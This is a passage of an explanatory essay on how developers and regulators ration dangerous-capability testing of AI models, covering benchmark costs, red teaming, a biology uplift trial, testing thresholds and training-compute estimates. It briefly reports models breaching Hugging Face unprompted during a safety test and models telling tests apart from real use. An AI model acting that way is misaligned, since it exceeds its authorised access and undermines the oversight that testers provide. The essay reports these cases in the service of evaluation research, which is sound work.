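# Risk-based scoping of AI evaluation: how developers and regulators decide which models get intensive testing

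## What AI evaluation involves and why it is rationed

AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its protections hold. Developers do most of it, both before and after release. Government institutes and independent organisations do some too, usually with access that the developer has chosen to give them. Much of the work is ordinary quality control. The expensive part is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack or producing a biological weapon.

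Nobody runs every such test on every model, because thorough tests take specialists, weeks of work and sometimes millions of dollars, and new models keep arriving. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide each model's testing intensity, meaning the number and depth of its tests, the expert time, the access testers get and the amount of outside review. The usual principle is proportionality, which means that the burden of testing should match the size and likelihood of the harm it could prevent. This principle is hard to apply because testers often learn how likely a harm is only by testing.

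### Models, products and safeguards

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines an AI model as a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. A chatbot on a website is a system, and the language model behind it is one component. The difference matters to testers because a chatbot may decline a question about nerve agents when a filter catches it, even though the model alone would have answered. Anyone who steals the model, or downloads it after the developer publishes it, gets it without the filter.

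Capability also differs from propensity, the tendency to use a capability in practice. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) argued that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model much less capable than the best can still have dangerous tendencies. In hacking, for example, capability is whether a model can break into a computer network, and propensity is whether it does so when nobody asked. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on their own during a safety test in July 2026. A model's safeguards, including its filters and its training to refuse, determine whether a criminal can get its help. Capability, propensity and safeguards each need a different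 test, and a good result on one does not carry over to the others.

### Question sets and agent tasks

The cheapest test is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can score. HELM, a broad set of language tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in access fees, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Researchers later found that cutting HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking of models nearly unchanged, and another team reduced a benchmark of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Benchmarks therefore suit capability screening, a cheap first pass over many models to decide which ones need expensive testing.

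For dangerous subjects, a benchmark is most useful when the model does badly. If a model knows less virology than a virologist, and the testers have made a real effort at elicitation (drawing out its full ability with good prompts, tools or extra training), they have some grounds for ruling out the worst outcomes. Testers can now rarely rule them out this way. On the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Scores that high can't rule out the worst outcomes, but they also don't establish that a person using the model could do the laboratory work.

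Agent tasks come closer to real work. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Each step requires at least one call to the model, and the software that connects the model to its tools, called a scaffold, affects both the score and the cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs for a group of public benchmarks, with a median of $22 to $276 per run, depending on the benchmark, and a maximum of $2,829. Running one agent on the whole group cost a median of roughly $800. On one coding benchmark, the cost of a single task ranged from 8 cents to $32. The coding tests in *EarlyEval* (2026) cost similar amounts per run, from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a longer test. Hugging Face estimates that PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from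 scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation.

Those prices are for a single run, but agents' results vary between runs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. A public comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000 with one run each. Eight runs each would cost about $320,000.

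Shortcuts help less with agent evaluations than with question sets. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranked agents in nearly the right order. When the scaffold changed, the smaller set predicted agents' scores much less reliably than their order. The order is enough for a leaderboard, but a regulator needs the score itself to apply a rule that depends on whether a model exceeds a fixed score, so the shortcut is less useful to regulators.

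The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has risen, reaching thousands of dollars for some models on one coding test. Part of the reason is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better the more one spends on running them, as Cottier pointed out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Testers must therefore pay more to measure a model's full ability, and those who economise may report a limit set by their budget rather than by the model.

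Even well-funded agent tests have limits. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer scores them all automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or waste. METR's researchers had listed these differences from real work themselves. Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a margin that ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set. Writing harder tasks costs money. One testing company told Axios that a tougher hacking benchmark would require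 buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece.

### Red teams and tests of safeguards

Red teaming is a structured attempt, by people or by other AI systems, to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards. Unlike a benchmark, it lets testers adjust their approach as they learn how the model responds. Vanschoren argued that fixed tests may miss unforeseen failures, and that experts can get around them. But red teaming can't prove that a model is safe. If five specialists find nothing in a week, a sixth specialist or a longer test might still have found a failure.

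Intensive evaluation mostly takes skilled people's time, and there are few of those people. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR had about 30 staff in the spring of 2026 and relied on philanthropy and on free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. METR took 11 weeks to investigate how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, published in November. That investigation reviewed a company's internal work and was not a red-teaming exercise, but it gives an idea of how long in-depth work takes. An organisation of METR's size cannot do many such investigations in a year.

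Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model hold. Some are inexpensive, such as AI Luminate, an automated benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that gives a system prompts inviting dangerous or illegal answers. Vanschoren reported that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A serious test needs skilled attackers who keep trying, as a real adversary would. Its result holds only for the configuration tested, so somebody should test again when the developer retunes a filter. A strong result also doesn't show what the model could do without the safeguards.

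### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do harm is an uplift trial, in which some people are given the model and others are not. Some trials run entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a paper from February 2026, covers 10 novices without a scientific background who worked through written questions over two months, and 47 with technical training, most of whom did one longer computing task each. A trial like this is manageable, but it doesn't show whether a model helps with laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

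*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' capability rather than that of the public products. Participants received goals but no protocols. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus common in research, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

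Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The trial is decent evidence that those models didn't have a huge effect, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

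The study was still worth doing, because almost everyone had guessed the result wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists beforehand what share of the AI group would finish. The median guess was 27%, while the virologists guessed 40%.

The 2025 result should not reassure anyone about models released since. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, but they tested models from mid-2025. GPT-5, which was added partway through the trial, could complete software tasks of about three hours by METR's estimate, compared with a very uncertain 12 hours for the Claude model released in the month of publication. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They found that 27 people in the AI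 group had used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt at the assembly task, and that the models had often given bad advice which 2026 models no longer give. Poor lab technique therefore explains only part of the result, and a repeat with current models could well find a larger effect.

### Time, people and money

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. That cost falls between the post's figures for two biology benchmarks: an estimated $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another. A benchmark can be reused on later models, but most now become too easy within months. The organiser considered talent a tighter constraint than money, and time the tightest for any single release, because a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and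 planning its launch. Four new frontier models (models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) came out while the novices were working.

The post's remedy is to run such trials perhaps twice a year and use them to check the less intensive tests that each model gets in between. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release. It does not work for models the public can download, because the developer cannot recall them.

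Whether money limits evaluation depends on who is paying. Hugging Face compares the cost of evaluation with the $50 million to $100 million cost of training a frontier model, next to which it looks negligible. For a university group, one run of an agent benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Outside testers also depend on developers' goodwill. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before release, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they share with other testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short windows and limited access both arise because companies let testers in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Some of the shortage therefore results from developers' choices.

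### Two meanings of "risk-based" and two kinds of threshold

Officials and companies use "risk-based" to describe two ways of allocating evaluation effort. Some sort models by capability, because they think the strongest general-purpose models can do the most damage, whatever their makers intended. Others sort tools by use, so a simple program that helps diagnose patients gets more scrutiny than a more capable one that writes poems. EU law does both, with one set of duties for systemic-risk models and another for high-risk uses. The two approaches select different systems, and an argument for one does not support the other.

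Vanschoren proposes a low-cost capability screen for every general-purpose model. Models that score above a set level would move on to targeted safety tests, as would models meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, even if their general scores were low.

The set level in that scheme is a testing threshold. Fuller testing is required once a model reaches that level of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), capability or some other measure. Reaching it does not show whether the model is dangerous. A safeguard threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections, and testing is meant to show whether a model has reached it. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the discovery that a system can substantially help people conduct cyberattacks as an example of a finding that would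 require action.

Intensive testing needs to start some way before a model needs safeguards, but people easily confuse the two points because both are called "the threshold". The filters that now screen for chemical and biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, according to the METR post, so a developer that starts testing only when a model is about to need them has started too late. Proof that a model is dangerous may not come in time either. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions against biological misuse because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice, months before Hong and colleagues had a result to publish.

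## The argument for testing the most capable models hardest

Developers and governments that ration testing usually give most of it to the most capable general-purpose models. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The severest harms require abilities that appear first in the most capable models.
2. New abilities are hardest to foresee in those models.
3. Expert testers are too scarce to examine every model in depth.
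4. Making every developer run full tests would burden small companies and uncover little.

The shortage of testers is easy to show. Testers have spent little time on weaker models, so the claim that testing these models would uncover little is the hardest to check.

### Severe harms and the frontier

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on advanced models, listed the abilities it considered most dangerous: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, hacking on a catastrophic scale, spreading highly persuasive disinformation, and evading human control. Models did not yet seem to have these abilities to a dangerous degree, so the paper proposed watching the models most likely to acquire them next, those that advanced the state of the art. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article from October 2024, proposed testing each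 new generation and raising the threshold whenever testers found nothing dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, added that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so more is at stake when they fail.

The best evidence comes from models' hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access.

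AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models best at hacking have always been closed. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by mid-2026, came out in June and did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from the previous November. That puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

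For hacking, then, the premise holds, but other models soon catch up with the frontier. This makes a frontier test more valuable, because its result is also an early warning about those models, though it leaves only a few months to act. AISI cautions that its results cover hacking alone. Some other dangers don't require a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites a narrow drug-discovery program that generated designs for over 40,000 toxic molecules, and leaves such tools to other rules.

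### Abilities that nobody predicted

The first of three problems in *Frontier AI Regulation* is the "unexpected capabilities problem". As developers use more data and computation, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations.

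Sceptics reply that the scoring creates the jump. If a test gives credit only for exactly correct sums, a model whose answers get steadily closer will score zero until it gets every digit right. They may well be right, but the danger can arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill grew steadily, because an attack program that almost works does no damage.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that sudden abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes 28 tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly with scale. On some tasks it got worse, on some it rose and fell, and on others it showed no trend or improved suddenly. These results support the claim that abilities are hard to foresee, but they also weaken the assumption that the biggest model is the best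 at everything.

AISI's forecasts show how hard it is to predict progress near the frontier. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

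The jump may not have surprised Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company didn't train the model on security tasks, and that the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, suggests that targeted training explains most of the improvement. If so, developers can foresee some dangerous abilities from what they train for, and testers should ask about training plans as well as general capability. The post's claim is only a suspicion, though, and outside testers often don't know what a developer trained for.

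A simpler reason to expect more surprises from a new frontier model is that neither it nor any similar model has been widely tested or used. A model somewhat behind the frontier resembles models that experts have already tested and millions of people have used. Users find abilities that developers missed, as they did when they discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers.

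### Scarce testers and small developers

AISI, one of the best-resourced government testers, examined just over 30 advanced models in about two years. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes the field as a handful of specialised organisations, mostly nonprofits, and the government institutes.

More funding could ease the shortage of testers. Bova and colleagues complain that very little is invested in testing compared with building models. With more testers, evaluators could test models further down the ranking, but they would still have reason to start with the most capable.

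Transformer's main concern is the burden on small developers. The article argues that measuring the dangerous capabilities of every new model would take thousands of evaluations and would be "a death knell for many startups". A duty limited to the frontier would affect far fewer developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Limiting the duty would also give regulators less to read. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models trained with over 10^23 operations, compared with two in 2017.

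The cost argument is partly convincing, because no start-up could pay for something like the $1.9 million laboratory trial. But Transformer compares frontier testing with full testing of every model, and a regulator could instead require inexpensive tests for most models. The claim that wider testing would uncover little is also partly circular, because it assumes that weaker models are rarely dangerous without the tests that would have measured this.

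### When more testing is worth the cost

The premises fit into one decision rule. Testers should keep testing a model while:

**probability of a dangerous capability × harm × chance that further testing finds it and leads to action > cost of the further testing**

Under this rule, a test that can't change anyone's decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. Testing did change a decision about Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a step-change in the model's ability to build working attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving it to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally. Sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. If they are right, the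 restriction was partly a false alarm, and the rule should count false alarms against a test's value.

Testers may also miss a danger that is there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bova and colleagues model this problem by placing dangers on a single scale of severity and assuming that testers report the highest level they detect, so a test result is a lower bound on the true level. In the simplest version, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the threshold the model has gone. If testers have a 50% chance of noticing at one distance, they have a 75% chance at twice that distance, and almost no chance when the model has only just crossed. Bova and colleagues therefore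 recommend dividing investment between tests near current abilities and tests for more severe dangers, so that a large jump doesn't go unnoticed for long.

EU law contains a looser version of the rule. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that an evaluation must be suitable (it provides useful information about the risk), necessary (no lighter test would work as well) and balanced (the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit). They suggest starting with lighter tests and moving to more intensive ones when the results are inconclusive or worrying.

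Their example uses three hacking evaluations. HonestCyberEval shows a model the stretch of code that contains a planted flaw, which makes the task easy, so the test is mainly useful for ruling models out. A model that succeeds could go on to BountyBench, which is closer to what security experts do, and then to CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody has a settled method for weighing what a test reveals against its burden, so regulators can use the rule to organise their judgement but can't yet calculate an answer from it.

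### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers have 1,000 expert-days to test 40 models. Each of the five most capable models has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and each of the other 35 has a 0.5% chance. The expected number of dangerous models is therefore 1 among the top five and 0.175 among the rest.

If the testers spread their time evenly, each model gets 25 days. Suppose a test of that length finds a dangerous capability in 20% of the models that have one. The testers then find 0.235 dangerous models on average (1.175 × 0.2).

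Alternatively, they could screen all 40 models for two days each and spend 200 days on each of four of the top five. If the longer test detects a dangerous capability 90% of the time, they would find 0.72 dangerous models on average (4 × 0.2 × 0.9), about three times as many. They would also have 120 days left.

The full test is less efficient per day, since it takes eight times the work but is only four and a half times as likely to detect a dangerous model. Concentrating full tests on the top group is still more efficient overall because each model there is 40 times as likely to be dangerous as one in the lower group. Full tests would take about 1,100 days for each dangerous model found in the top group, compared with about 44,000 days in the lower group.

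If each lower-ranked model instead has a 3% chance of being dangerous, concentrating tests on the top models still finds more dangerous models. But the 35 lower-ranked models, none of which gets a full test, contain about one dangerous model on average. The fifth top model, which isn't fully tested either, adds 0.2 to that average.

| Chance that each lower-ranked model is dangerous | Found by spreading | Found by concentrating | Dangerous models among the 36 without a full test |
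|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.235 | 0.72 | 0.375 |
| 3% | 0.41 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 7.4% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.8 |

The result depends most on how well the ranking tracks danger. If the ranking were unrelated to danger, every model would have the same 2.9% chance of being dangerous, and four long tests would find only 0.11 dangerous models, less than half as many as spreading the testing would find. The result also depends on how reliably the tests detect dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could make the most capable ones the hardest to test. In the original example, concentrating the testing would still find more dangerous models as long as the long tests caught more than about 29% of dangerous capabilities.

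The example also treats every miss as equally harmful, but missing a dangerous open-weight model does more harm because the developer can't recall it. With a 3% chance in the lower group, spreading becomes the better choice once a dangerous model there would do more than about 2.5 times the harm of one at the top. Testers who concentrate on closed frontier models should therefore make exceptions for strong models whose developers plan to publish the weights.

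### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation also uses thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny, but its measures track danger much better. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argues that thresholds for the risk of aircraft colliding with obstacles near airports work because the link between the measurement and the harm is direct and well evidenced. Engineers can estimate how a taller crane near a runway changes the risk of a collision, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much more likely a biological attack becomes when a model's general score rises by ten points.

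*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models into two groups. A model just below the line may be nearly identical to one just above it. This is a reason to apply AI thresholds flexibly rather than to abandon them.

### Present harms

Some critics object that testing for catastrophes takes attention from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and a possible distraction from nearer problems such as child sexual exploitation material, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Cohere worries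 that companies' safety teams may have to work on hypothetical risks instead of bias and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this objection. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some read headlines presenting AI as a threat to humanity. The headlines made them think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. One experiment suggested a small drop in how seriously people rated the impact of those harms, but a larger follow-up did not reproduce it.

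This is good evidence about public opinion but little evidence about budgets. A regulator that assigns its few evaluators to weapons tests has fewer people to look at bias, whatever the public thinks. Still, spreading the weapons tests across more models wouldn't fix that. Testing a small chatbot for virology doesn't help victims of sexual deepfakes, and even Transformer concedes that compute thresholds don't suit such problems well. The objection supports a separate budget for present harms. Some frontier risks are also no longer speculative, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

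### Incumbents and the line

Regulators need the leading developers' expertise to decide which models to test and how, which gives those companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour. An incumbent might want a high threshold for intensive testing that exempts most of its own models, or a low one that burdens its rivals. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends drawing on companies' knowledge while watching for industry capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which discusses regulating whole companies rather than single models, also treats capture as a crucial problem.

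Transformer replies that having no threshold would help incumbents most, because only they could afford to test everything. That is a good answer to anyone who wants full tests for all models, but it doesn't settle who chooses the tests or decides what counts as a pass. A company could gain more from influencing those choices than from moving the threshold. Regulators can reduce the risk by employing their own technical experts and by choosing measures that outsiders can verify.

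### Untested models

Concentrating tests on the most capable models may also lead people to assume that models below the threshold are safe. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) warns that, within a single evaluation, testers should treat a scenario as unexamined rather than safe if they gave it few trials because it had shown no failures. The same reasoning applies to models that get little testing because they fall below the threshold.

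Frontier tests provide some indirect reassurance. If testers find that a leading model can't help with an attack, a general-purpose model that performs similarly six months later probably can't either, unless its developer has given it specialised training. Random spot checks could add direct evidence, but testers would need a lot of them. If 3% of lower-ranked models were dangerous, testers who checked all 35 in the example without error would still have a 34% chance of finding none. They would need about 100 clean results to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. That is roughly three times the number of models AISI tested in two years, so several institutes would have to pool their results.

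## Training compute as the first filter

Regulators usually first select models by training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, and American rules have mostly used 10^26. Training compute is easy to calculate and available early, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to how dangerous it is. Developers have also found a growing number of ways to improve models with little additional training compute.

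### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the estimate includes only those.

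| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active, 15.5 trillion tokens | 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

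The trillion-parameter model is the largest of the three but takes the least computation to train. If every token passed through all its parameters, the total would be 9.3 × 10^25, about nine times the EU's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model would need roughly 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast they are performed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 4,000 A100s would take about three months to reach 10^25 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

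A developer can read these figures from its own records. Outsiders often have to estimate them, because many companies no longer publish them. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, bases its estimates on the hardware and training time, the reported cost, or the model's benchmark scores, depending on what is available. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

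Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting training compute matters little when the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is fair if the aim is to identify a generation of models, but a legal duty starts at a specific compute threshold, so regulators need the developer's own records for models near it.

### Why start with compute

Much of Heim and Koessler's argument is about timing. A company plans a large training run well in advance and can estimate the compute before it starts, so a regulator can ask for tight security during training, when thieves could already steal the model. Nobody can know how many users a model will have until after its release, or test its abilities until it exists.

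Compute is also easy to check. The company that rents the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its training data. A regulator might have to repeat the tests to verify a claim about capability, and few regulators have the staff to do that.

Evasion is harder to assess. A developer could make a model do badly on a benchmark while leaving its underlying ability intact, but one that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model. Transformer adds that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when it would probably get caught. This is a good answer to worries about fraud, but it doesn't address legal avoidance, in which a developer stays under the threshold and improves the model by methods that the compute count doesn't include.

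The last advantage is that more compute costs more money, so a threshold spares universities and start-ups. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a low rental price. This protection weakens as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the rental price per operation falls to match, the $7 million run will cost about $2 million in 2027.

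Heim and Koessler also warn against using compute alone. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All three relationships are loose, so compute is an even looser guide to risk. If each had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

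They conclude that compute should decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, while the test results should decide which protections a model needs. A cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. EU law already treats large websites this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it creates, even though reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

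### Order 14110

The United States first adopted a compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of any red teaming. The order did not require red teaming, but Heim and Koessler expected companies to do some anyway, since reporting none would look irresponsible. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

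President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations. The order also covered planned training, so xAI may have owed the government a notice before the revocation. But no model known to exceed the general threshold came out during the almost 15 months that the order was in force. Its drafters had deliberately aimed at the next generation of models, but as a result, the best-known compute threshold provides almost no evidence on how well such thresholds work.

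The Biden administration used the order's 10^26 threshold again in export rules issued in its last days. The Trump administration dropped both the order and the rules, but state legislatures later adopted the threshold.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold efficiency gain each year. *The Price of Progress* also estimated a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

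More recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and includes training done after the main run. One method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, gives a sixtyfold yearly gain for matching a capability that some model already has.

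If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations takes 10^25 ÷ g^t after t years. After three years the results are:

| Yearly gain | Compute needed three years later |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 3× (the older standard figure) | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1 × 10^22 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^19 |

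The last row can't be right for general ability, because it implies that one A100 chip could train a model about as good as the original GPT-4 in three days. Ho is also wary of the tenfold figure. It implies a millionfold gain over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs do not look very different.

Ho gives two explanations for gains on this scale. Much of the improvement probably comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Someone has to train those stronger models first, and those training runs may well exceed the compute threshold. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones, so a very small model would miss some of the gains. In one set of experiments Ho cites, the transformer design behind today's language models was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and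 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

The higher rates in the table therefore probably overstate how far dangerous abilities will spread to models trained with little compute. A direct comparison suggests a slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far better on a general-knowledge benchmark. Ho converts this difference into an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. But even if efficiency only doubles each year, after three years a fixed threshold will be eight times too high to catch models of the same ability.

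This drift makes it harder to control known dangers more than it makes it harder to find new ones. The leading developers use the same efficiency gains and still spend the most, so a new ability will probably still appear first in a model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. A few years later, other developers can reproduce it well below that threshold, where no duty to test applies.

### What the count leaves out

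Officials could account for efficiency gains by lowering the compute threshold every year or so, but a 2025 essay by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes three other problems that a lower threshold won't fix.

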